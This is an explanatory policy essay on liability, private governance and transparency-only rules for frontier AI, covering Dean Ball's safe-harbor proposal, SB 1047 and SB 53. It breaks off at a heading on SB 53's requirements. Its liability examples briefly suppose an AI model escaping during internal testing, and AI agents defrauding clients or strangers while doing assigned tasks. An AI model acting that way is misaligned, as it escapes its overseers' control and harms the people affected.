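# Private governance and transparency-only rules for frontier AI: proposals, laws and their reception among conservatives who expect AGI

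## Frontier AI, liability law and conservatives who expect AGI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some leading researchers and executives expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, within years. American lawmakers could respond with licensing, which would require a company to get a regulator's permission before developing or releasing a powerful system. They could instead rely on existing law, which mostly means that people who are harmed can sue afterwards.

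Two proposals fall between those options. Under private governance, the government authorizes private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them. In the original version, developers received protection from lawsuits in exchange. Transparency-only rules require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to leave employees free to report danger, but they don't require anyone to approve what developers do. The effect of either proposal depends on the law that already applies to AI developers, which is mostly negligence law.

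### How negligence works in an AI case

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully injured them. Judges in each state have made most of it, case by case, and it covers new technologies without new legislation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some courts may also start treating AI models as products, which would subject them to stricter rules.

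*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of how a negligence case would run. A company releases a powerful model without carefully testing how criminals could misuse it and without effective safeguards. A customer uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Suppose one of the victims, a hospital, sues the developer.

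The hospital must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. The hospital was never a customer, but the duty extends to everyone whose person or property the developer foreseeably puts at risk. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional injuries. Ramakrishnan notes that if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, the consumer may have no claim under existing doctrine.

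The next question is whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome the missing precaution would have been, as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance, explains in a post on the duty of care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose better safeguards would have cost the developer $2 million and removed a 5 percent chance of a worm doing $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so omitting the safeguards was unreasonable. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for frontier AI, and in practice courts rely on industry standards and expert witnesses.

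The developer will argue that a criminal did the damage. Most courts now treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that ends the developer's liability if the developer could not have foreseen it. Several companies have publicly warned that people might misuse their models in this way, which weakens any claim that they could not have foreseen it. But courts can interpret foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability was bad policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

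Finally, the hospital must prove causation by showing either that the customer could not have built or used the worm without the model, or that the safeguards would have prevented the customer from doing so. This may be the hardest part because a victim may never learn that AI was involved, and several companies may stand between the developer and the harm.

Courts have begun to hear cases against AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son's dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. A federal court in Florida let the negligence claim proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care required. By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm suits, including 30 new ones over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and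 Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

Lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University come closest to the worm example, because the plaintiffs blame a developer for a user's attack on other people. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting that defense.

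In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) thinks negligence law is the wrong way to handle this kind of misuse. A railroad can go wrong in only a limited number of ways, so foreseeability limits its liability. But people use intelligence in everything they do, and Ball finds it hard to name a misuse that the developer of a human-level system could not have foreseen. He points out that victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he would treat AI as the same sort of basic infrastructure.

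This argument is weaker than it seems, because foreseeability is one element among several, and a developer that took reasonable precautions should win even if everyone foresaw the misuse. Ball's argument about who decides is stronger. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI safety, years after the event, in whichever cases happened to reach trial.

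Scholars who view tort law more favorably also see limits to it. A court cannot collect more than a company is worth, so the threat of a suit adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best foundation in tort law for AI liability, but he expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to check developers before harm occurs.

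### Four degrees of legal protection

A legislature can encourage developers to submit to an outside check by offering them protection in court. The table lists levels of protection from strongest to weakest, supposing that a private body had certified the model before the customer wrote the worm.

| Legal effect of the certificate | What happens to the hospital's suit |
|---|---|
| Immunity, or a full safe harbor | The suit fails even if the developer was careless, unless the case fits an exception in the statute. |
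| Affirmative defense | The developer must raise and prove the fact that it held a certificate. Once it does, the hospital loses, even with proof of negligence. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the developer took due care. The hospital can overcome it with contrary evidence. |
| Evidence only | The developer shows the jury the certificate, and the jury gives it whatever weight it thinks right. |

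Ball's proposal would give a certified developer a full safe harbor from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a system escaped during internal testing and began defrauding people.

SB 813, a California private-governance bill, began in the second row of the table. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes an affirmative defense that covered everything except intentional misconduct. The committee's analysts called this near-total immunity, with some justification. How demanding an affirmative defense is depends on what the defendant has to prove, and a developer can prove that it holds a certificate by producing it. In this setting, the top two rows of the table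 are therefore almost equivalent.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This presumption would change little for either side, because it is easy to rebut and the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. Ball concedes that some companies might not join a scheme that offered only a presumption. He also suggests a full safe harbor for smaller harms, with a presumption or no protection above some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage.

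The approach in the bottom row needs no legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that compliance with a regulation or standard is by default evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof of it. The Consumer Attorneys of California likewise argued, in opposing SB 813, that if a private body produced meaningful standards, a company that met them could already tell the jury that it had.

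### SB 1047 and its veto

Both intermediate proposals respond to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a failed bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Its central concept, "critical harm," covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI model committing serious crimes with little human supervision.

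Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit. They would have had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

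The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computation, a first penalty could reach $10 million, plus any damages. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to the state and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the computing thresholds.

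No official had to approve a model before release, so none of this amounted to a license. But the main duty was to take "reasonable care," and a developer would have learned only in court whether it had done so. The quality of its safety protocol and how it compared with other developers' would have been relevant but not conclusive.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This second objection is partly right, because computing power and cost determined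 which models the bill covered, but the duties it imposed concerned only critical harms.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, accepted that the state might have to act alone, and asked for evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology. Private governance would meet the request for adaptability because expert bodies would revise the standards as AI changed. Developers would also know in advance what care required of them. Disclosure laws such as SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, address the complaint about rigid standards by requiring developers to publish their safety practices without dictating those practices.

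### Conservatives who expect AGI

Much of the American right opposed SB 1047 and would oppose most of its successors. A smaller group generally favors deregulation and also thinks AGI is likely within years. "Conservatives who expect AGI" describes people with that outlook, who belong to no common organization and disagree about many things.

Several conservatives who expect AGI have worked at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology think tank in Washington. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024), Samuel Hammond, an economist there, argued that most proposed AI regulation was ill-conceived or premature, but that the government should still watch the frontier companies closely. In his earlier essays, *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he warned that cheap and widespread AI could overwhelm institutions built for a slower world, and that society might then slide into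 disorder or accept a far more intrusive government.

Ball comes from the same circle. When he published his framework in April 2025, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, a fellow at Fathom and a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. He then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, and co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before returning to FAI. In June 2026, FAI's president and executive vice president announced that he would start at OpenAI on July 6 and remain a nonresident senior fellow at FAI (Graves and Bodach 2026, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*). His new team works on OpenAI's frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*.

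Ball's jobs are relevant to judging his arguments. Fathom, one of his employers, sponsored SB 813 and told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of bodies qualified to become a certifier under the bill. Ball's framework carries a note that the views are his alone, but in it he proposed a market that Fathom hoped to enter. He took the OpenAI job fifteen months later, so it cannot explain his 2025 argument. It is relevant to anything he has written on liability since, because OpenAI is the defendant in dozens of the lawsuits at issue.

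Deregulators usually respond to a new technology by punishing harmful uses and leaving its makers alone. Ball keeps that as the main rule but thinks frontier AI also needs oversight, largely because its capabilities become cheaper so quickly. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year. With computing costs falling too, a capability that only rich companies can afford would cost roughly a tenth as much about a year later, and criminals would soon have it. If AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have to chase each one, and a law that punishes only harmful use gives the developer little reason to prevent them.

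The small number of frontier companies also makes oversight easier for people who distrust government to accept. The state can monitor a few firms without a large new bureaucracy, and rules for those firms don't apply to the rest of the economy. The same firms hold most of the relevant information. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for checking training data for security flaws, making a model's safeguards harder to defeat, or reporting its test results to the public.

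There is also a tactical argument for deregulators to support modest rules before a disaster. If one came while no rules were in place, a frightened legislature might pass much stricter rules than any now proposed. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and Ball's framework does not rely on it. The sudden shock he worries about there is a court decision. He writes that a single bad ruling could push the American industry off course for far longer than a month while it competes with China.

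Ball and Hammond disagree about how to identify the companies that need oversight. In his theses, Hammond endorsed computing thresholds as a temporary way to identify the frontier labs for safety testing and disclosure, and considered them about as light-touch as regulation could be. Ball considers such thresholds obsolete almost as soon as they are adopted. When developers learned to improve models through heavy additional training after the initial run, many existing thresholds missed the resulting "reasoning" models, though these were plainly at the frontier. He prefers entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics trigger rules that cover everything it develops.

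Hammond and Ball also draw different conclusions from the weakness of government agencies. In May 2024 Hammond testified before a House appropriations subcommittee in support of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Ball cites that testimony as evidence that Congress badly underfunds even an agency whose mission both parties support. He concludes that Congress would probably underfund an AI regulator too, and that private donors would fund a private one more reliably.

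## The case for private regulators licensed by government

Ball expects that Congress would underfund a public AI regulator, so his April 2025 framework gives the job to licensed private regulators. Developers would decide whether to take part.

### How the system would work

The framework contains almost no safety rules. Ball doubts that anyone yet knows how to solve the problems that frontier AI will raise, so he designs a procedure for finding out. It has seven parts:

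1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical and legal credibility and can show that they are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may seek a certificate from any of these regulators or ignore them all. The regulator checks that the developer meets its published standards for safety and security, and repeats the audit once a year.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
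4. The commission periodically audits each regulator and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A regulator can end a developer's protection if the developer stops complying with the standards.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a regulator that was itself negligent, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer that the regulator certified then loses its protection.

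A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with outside experts appointed by Congress and the president. Ball wants to keep its powers narrow so that politicians cannot use it for other purposes. The commission would have no broad power to write rules, and it would judge would-be regulators only on whether they had the technical ability to do the checks they proposed. At first it would have no fixed measure of whether a regulator was succeeding. Ball suggests that lawmakers could add a measure, such as the number of injuries involving certified companies' models, once enough data existed.

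The commission should license several regulators, because competition would discourage them from adding costly requirements. Ball also hopes they will try different methods. He expects AI systems to write new safety tests and AI agents to monitor compliance, and he thinks private bodies will discover these methods sooner than an agency would. Some regulators might specialize, for instance in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and modify. The same regulators could work in every state that adopted the system, so each state would not need its own set of standards.

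### What the safe harbor leaves out

The safe harbor does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, or claims under civil rights, consumer protection or environmental statutes. A certified developer would also have the same liability as any other company for injuries to visitors on its premises or employees at work.

Ball wants the certificate's legal protection to match the risks that the private regulators check for. They would check for risks of physical injury and lost property, which are the usual subjects of tort suits, so the certificate would block tort suits. If a legislature also wanted them to check for algorithmic bias, it would have to add protection from civil rights claims. The system would not cover physical products such as self-driving cars and robots, which Ball thinks existing law handles reasonably well.

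*Putting Private Governance into Action*, an earlier version that Ball published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, gave certified developers more protection, blocking every tort claim against them in the state. A reader asked what would happen if a certified startup's AI agent, built to give financial advice to the elderly, cheated its clients out of millions. Ball replied in the comments that much would depend on whether the developer ran the agent itself or sold the model to other firms that did.

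The later, narrower wording still leaves unclear whether the safe harbor covers fraud that an agent commits on its own. If a customer gives an agent a lawful task and the agent defrauds a stranger while carrying it out, nobody has misused the model, so the safe harbor should not apply. But the developer was not the one using the model, and it could argue that the customer's poor supervision was a kind of misuse. A statute would have to settle this as agents do more work unattended.

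### Why not a single agency?

Ball draws on public choice economics, which treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. Its best-known warning is about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Ball accepts this but adds that many other groups would want to influence an AI agency. Educators, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies could lose business to AI, and an agency with broad power over frontier models would give them a single place to lobby for slowing AI down. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

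This is a good argument against an agency with general authority over AI, but it is weaker against one that Congress limited to catastrophic risks, because lawyers and educators would gain little from lobbying it. Ball protects his own commission from interest groups by giving it a narrow job, and Congress could do the same with an agency.

Ball's practical objections are harder to meet by redrafting a statute. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he finds it hard to imagine governing AI without using AI. Developers also need to share safety findings with one another, but antitrust law makes it risky to do so directly, and they may not trust an agency that could use the information against them. He would have them share findings through a neutral private body, and notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has begun to play this role. He does not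 claim that government is uniquely unable to hire experts, since by most accounts the American and British AI safety institutes recruited well.

*On Private Governance*, an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, makes a more basic argument. Governments can imprison people and seize their property, so Americans have sensibly bound them to stable, predictable rules, which make them bad at experimenting. A private body has no such powers, so it can safely change its rules often. The safe harbor undermines this argument, because once a private certificate can defeat a hospital's lawsuit, the regulator's experiments affect people who never agreed to them, and the courts enforce the result.

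### Is AI like the telephone?

Besides distrusting judges and juries to set safety standards, Ball argues that few tort cases reach trial, so few produce precedents to guide other companies. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the compensation courts award, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. A federal program for vaccine injuries is estimated to deliver 85 percent to victims. In the 1980s, fear of liability left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggling to get insurance.

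Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm.

Ball's main argument builds on the comparison with phone companies. He calls AI a platform technology, one the rest of the economy depends on, and adds electricity as another example. An electricity company is liable if it neglects a transmission line that then starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. *Where We Are Headed Part II*, another Hyperdimensional essay, extends the pattern to railroads and the internet. Ball argues that in each case the United States removed or severely limited providers' tort liability for misuse but left them subject to many statutes.

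The comparison with electricity is strongest as an account of blame. A company that supplies something with countless uses cannot vet them all, and the person who commits the crime is the main wrongdoer. The comparison also clearly fits Ball's distinction between a customer's misuse and the developer's own conduct, because a criminal's use of electricity is different from a utility's neglect of a power line.

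The comparison with utilities fails because AI developers can do more about misuse. A power company cannot make electricity that won't run a scammer's computer, but a developer can train its model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer. The model may also supply skills that the criminal lacked, whereas a phone company does not write the scammer's script. Ball himself includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards he thinks frontier developers should provide. The comparison fits open-weight models somewhat better, because a developer usually cannot monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

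The history of these industries also supports mandatory regulation rather than the opt-in system Ball proposes. He points out that many of them are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and says they are protected because statutes and regulation deal with misuse better than lawsuits do. But an electric utility cannot opt out of its regulator, whereas under Ball's proposal a frontier developer could decline to deal with any private regulator. Ball could answer that a developer that opted out would still face lawsuits, so every company would be governed by either a private regulator or the courts. That answer works only if lawsuits are a tolerable way to govern misuse, which he denies.

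Vaccines are another precedent that fits Ball's proposal poorly. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, also from Hyperdimensional, lists the Covid vaccine with rocket launches and cell phone towers as innovations whose makers have limited tort liability. But the vaccine program that Ball praises for its efficiency exists to pay injured people. His proposal has no compensation fund, so the hospital in the worm example could recover damages only from the criminal, who may be impossible to find.

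Ramakrishnan also starts from the generality of AI models but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that negligence law is itself general and flexible, and that it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

### When a regulator is too lenient

Private regulators would compete for developers' business, and they may win it most easily by demanding little. Ball's main answer to this problem is a rule that if the government revokes a regulator's license, all of that regulator's clients lose their protection.

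Suppose companies A and B both choose regulator C because it has a reputation for leniency. C overlooks weak safeguards in B's model, and a customer uses the model to do serious damage. The commission investigates, finds that C ignored violations and revokes its license. Both companies lose their safe harbor, although A did nothing wrong, and are exposed to ordinary tort suits until another regulator certifies them. A can probably find one, but B may struggle, because few regulators would want to risk their own licenses by certifying it. If both companies foresee this, they should avoid C from the start.

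Hyperdimensional published a more colorful version, in which the regulator makes informal deals with a developer that is short of computing power. The developer skips an expensive fix for a known security flaw, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users.

The rule may do little for the people B's model has already harmed. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball mentioned retroactive liability for the harm that led to the revocation, but only as a possible addition. Without it, A and B seem to lose protection only for later harms. B's existing victims could recover damages only if B had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, not merely careless.

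The commission also might not carry out its threat to revoke a regulator's license. One commenter asked what would stop a cavalier regulator from certifying companies with as little oversight as possible, and what would make a regulator care ten times as much about risks ten times as large. Ball answered on Hyperdimensional that revocation is so expensive for a state that only quite bad harm would prompt it, which gives regulators a reason to worry most about major harms.

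But the expense also makes it harder for the commission to close a lenient regulator. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so closing a regulator that had certified most of them would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. A developer might then be safest with the most popular regulator, however lenient. The commission could refuse to renew the regulator's license at the next periodic review, but that would leave the same developers without a regulator. A statute could reduce the problem by allowing smaller penalties, such as fines on the regulator, or by limiting how many developers one regulator may certify.

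### A $500 million threshold

Ball's optional $500 million threshold would limit the full safe harbor to smaller harms. Suppose B holds a valid certificate and was careless, but not grossly so. If a customer's worm does $300 million of damage, the victims recover nothing from B.

If the worm does $700 million of damage, B would either keep a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or face an ordinary negligence suit, depending on which version the legislature chose. The outcome would usually be the same, because the presumption is so easy to rebut. Since the threshold determines which rule applies to the incident, B could owe the whole $700 million, not just the $200 million above the threshold.

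This would have odd effects. If the worm hit 1,000 hospitals and each lost $300,000 in the smaller attack or $700,000 in the larger one, whether any one hospital could sue would depend on how much the others had lost. B's potential bill would jump from nothing to $500 million at the threshold, so both sides would fight over the total. Damages are hard to estimate without litigation, which the safe harbor exists to prevent. Ball recognizes this and says the statute would have to name a neutral party to make the estimate beforehand.

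The threshold also fits poorly with Ball's view of deterrence. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, he agreed with the scholars who think liability does little to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. A threshold would allow lawsuits over the largest losses, where he expects them to deter least, and block lawsuits over smaller losses that a company could afford to pay. He accepts this because he does not trust courts to handle the smaller cases well.

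### Regulatory markets, where the choice is compulsory

Much of Ball's design comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first proposed their approach in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they describe two problems that any AI regulation has to solve. The first is that governments lack the technical skill to turn aims such as safety into detailed requirements. The second is that industry has the skill, but voters can't control how it weighs the public's safety against other goals.

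Under this proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that show their methods achieve them. Companies must then buy regulation from a licensed regulator. They can choose and switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. But regulators should not be able to compete by lowering standards, because one that misses the required outcomes risks its license. The government can also suspend a license or attach conditions to it, which it can threaten more readily than revocation.

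Hadfield and Clark use the example of a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would decide which companies qualified for a license. A company's tests would have to justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks could not make a model significantly more helpful to would-be bioterrorists. The panel would refine this criterion as it learned more.

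Ball made participation voluntary and added the safe harbor as the main reason to join. He also removed, at least at first, the public outcomes that Hadfield and Clark think make private regulation legitimate. Certified developers must meet "an elevated standard of care," but the private regulators work out what that means. Organizations that voters do not control would therefore decide how much risk the public should accept.

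Voluntary participation also lets developers opt out if standards become demanding. Ball regards this as a market test, in which companies choose between private governance and the existing tort system. The test would show which system suits developers but little about which better protects everyone else, since the hospital in the worm example doesn't get to choose.

Both versions need enough customers to support competition between regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could hardly sustain several regulators that each have more than one client and risk losing business. Frontier AI doesn't have many more developers than that. Hadfield and Clark also accept that the government would still need its own money and expertise to supervise the private regulators. As warnings, they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and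 the aviation authority's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Ball argues that private donors can make up for limited funding from Congress, but his argument doesn't cover the cost of this government supervision.

### Voluntary standards without a safe harbor

Private standards can exist without licensed regulators or legal protection. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely on voluntary standards organizations, in which engineers, companies and often academics and civil society groups agree on specifications that anyone may adopt or ignore. Much of the internet developed this way. Wi-Fi became the main wireless link between devices and local networks because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to fill that role. When some early web developers found one standards organization too slow, they founded another.

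Mueller and Yoo would keep tort law in force, and compliance with a standard would remain only evidence of reasonable care. They admit that companies have less reason to adopt safety standards than Wi-Fi, because a product that ignores a networking standard may not work with other products, while a safety standard may only add costs. They expect the threat of regulation, public criticism and legal risk to push companies to adopt safety standards anyway. Their system therefore relies partly on lawsuits to make voluntary standards work, and Ball's safe harbor would remove that incentive.

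Hadfield and Clark reject this reliance on standards organizations. They point to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. It requires a company to adopt objectives such as fairness and assess its impact on human rights, but lets the company decide what these mean in technical terms. Most of the experts who write such standards work for the companies that will use them. Hadfield and Clark think this was acceptable for screw threads and steam boilers because everyone agrees on goals such as preventing boiler explosions. AI standards often involve choices that the public disagrees about.

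For frontier risks, this criticism is only partly right. Almost everyone agrees that AI models should not help terrorists make biological weapons, but people disagree about how much cost and delay to accept for a given reduction in that risk. Engineers have no special authority on that question.

Mueller and Yoo point out that regulating by outcome works for air pollution because regulators can measure emissions, but that many AI risks are hard to measure. The problem is worst for catastrophes, because no regulator can show that its clients have a low rate of disasters when none has happened yet. The bioweapons example therefore depends on a panel's judgment. Ball's regulators would face the same difficulty, with even less public guidance on what to aim for.

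### Can anyone certify an advanced model?

Ball's newsletter version drew detailed criticism from people who liked much of it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, commented on a copy of the post, and Ball replied to some of the comments. Brundage then made the document public in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. He found many of the idea's properties appealing and thought it might have a chance politically at the time. The exchange reached no conclusion. Brundage wrote that Ball's thoughtful replies left him unsure whether he endorsed all of his own comments, and that he had more to say but no time to write it.

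A reader copied some comments from that document to Hyperdimensional, where their authorship is unclear. According to the comments, nobody can yet provide meaningful assurance about advanced AI systems, so even an honest certificate would prove little. The comments also describe liability as one of the best protections against dangers that nobody has identified, which a technical standard cannot cover. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly call safe harbors a risky bet while the size of AI risks remains uncertain.

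When another commenter on Hyperdimensional complained that existing safety assessments were not good enough to support a certificate, Ball largely agreed, but replied that the science had improved over the previous year and would be more mature by the time any such law took effect. The commenter had also suggested insurance as a more direct method. Ball answered that insurers stay away because they cannot calculate the risks, and that wider use of AI would eventually provide the data. The commenter pointed out that certifiers would be equally ignorant in the meantime, which seems right. More data will help insurers and certifiers assess frequent harms such as fraud, but they cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to learn how likely catastrophes are.

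### Transformative AI and national security

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's preference for a market-driven system but doubts that it would work in the most dangerous cases. A developer that believes its next model will transform the world may expect that change to matter far more than any later lawsuit. Protection from lawsuits would then be worth little to the developer, and it could leave the system. A private regulator would have no power to stop it, whereas a legislature could authorize a government agency to intervene before release. Leicht thinks such cases are a small share of the plausible outcomes but include many of the ways AI could go badly wrong.

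This objection is especially serious for people who expect AGI soon, because they think the case could plausibly arise. It also applies to tort law, since a company that ignores the reward for certification would ignore the threat of liability. Ball says his system is for the transition to advanced AI and that an altogether different one may be appropriate afterward, but the developer in Leicht's example would make its decision during the transition.

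If the government might have to intervene, it needs experts who can recognize a dangerous model. Leicht points out that these experts would have to examine much the same systems as the private regulators. He could accept the duplication, but he worries that politicians would stop paying for public expertise once private bodies handled the everyday work. An article in The Dispatch makes the same prediction and says lawmakers would grow complacent. Ball's list of safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security testing before release, which would keep some expertise in government. But this testing would depend on congressional funding that he does not expect.

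National security could weaken the system in other ways. As governments come to treat frontier AI as a strategic asset, a developer could claim that its secrets would not be safe with a private regulator. Leicht notes that this claim would be much harder to make against direct government oversight. Favored developers might win exemptions while their competitors remained under the ordinary standards. The government could instead require private regulators to meet strict security rules. Leicht prefers that outcome, but the expense would keep new regulators out and let officials decide, in effect, which ones could exist. The government could pay for the security, but the regulators would then depend on the public budgets that Ball hoped to avoid.

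Leicht also objects that developers will seek a safe harbor only if they fear tort liability, so a legislature that adopts the system has a reason to leave bad liability rules in place. Those rules would still burden makers of other new technologies, who would have no private regulator to join. Ball had written in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht replied that Ball's system depends on that liability remaining in place and exposes developers to it again whenever they lose their certificates.

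## The case for disclosure rules without government approval

Private regulators would have to certify AI systems, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Transparency-only rules require less, because developers only have to describe their own precautions.

The first argument for these rules is that legislators would mostly be guessing if they required particular safety measures, because researchers still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Developers hold most of the evidence, so requiring them to publish it is the most direct way to get it.

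Disclosure rules should also add little work for developers. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball points out that most frontier developers already write documents of this kind. A law would still be useful because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. California's legislators also found that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient.

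A disclosure law gives no official the power to block a release. This will appeal to people who worry about regulatory capture, because lobbyists gain little from influencing an office that only receives reports. The lack of that power is also the main weakness of disclosure, because a developer bound only by a disclosure law could report a serious danger accurately and carry on. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that if the federal government learned of an imminent catastrophe, its experts would need legal authority to respond.

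Published safety plans could also make negligence law work better. On the Lawfare podcast after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball called transparency about safety plans "just a good idea in general" and said it would help clarify what reasonable care requires. The hospital in the worm example could compare the developer's published safeguards with those of its competitors and with what the developer actually did.

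### The report behind SB 53

In September 2024 Newsom asked three experts for advice on governing frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to the Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Their working group published its final report in June 2025.

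*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies had not settled on common norms for disclosure, and that outsiders knew too little about how the companies acquire data, secure their models and test them before release. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach but took no position on any bill. Under this approach, companies would publish information under clear standards, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. A reporting system would collect information about harms after release.

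The working group also argued that lawmakers need not wait for harm to occur, because simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries count as evidence too. If only past harm counted, a legislature could not justify any rule about catastrophes that have never happened.

Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the report. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch." The bill adopted the working group's ideas about publication, whistleblowers and incident reports but did less about verification. An earlier version required yearly outside audits from 2030. Transformer reported that legislators removed this requirement shortly before the final votes, leaving enforcement heavily dependent on employees who speak up. The final act also omits the legal protection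 for outside researchers.

### What SB 53 requires

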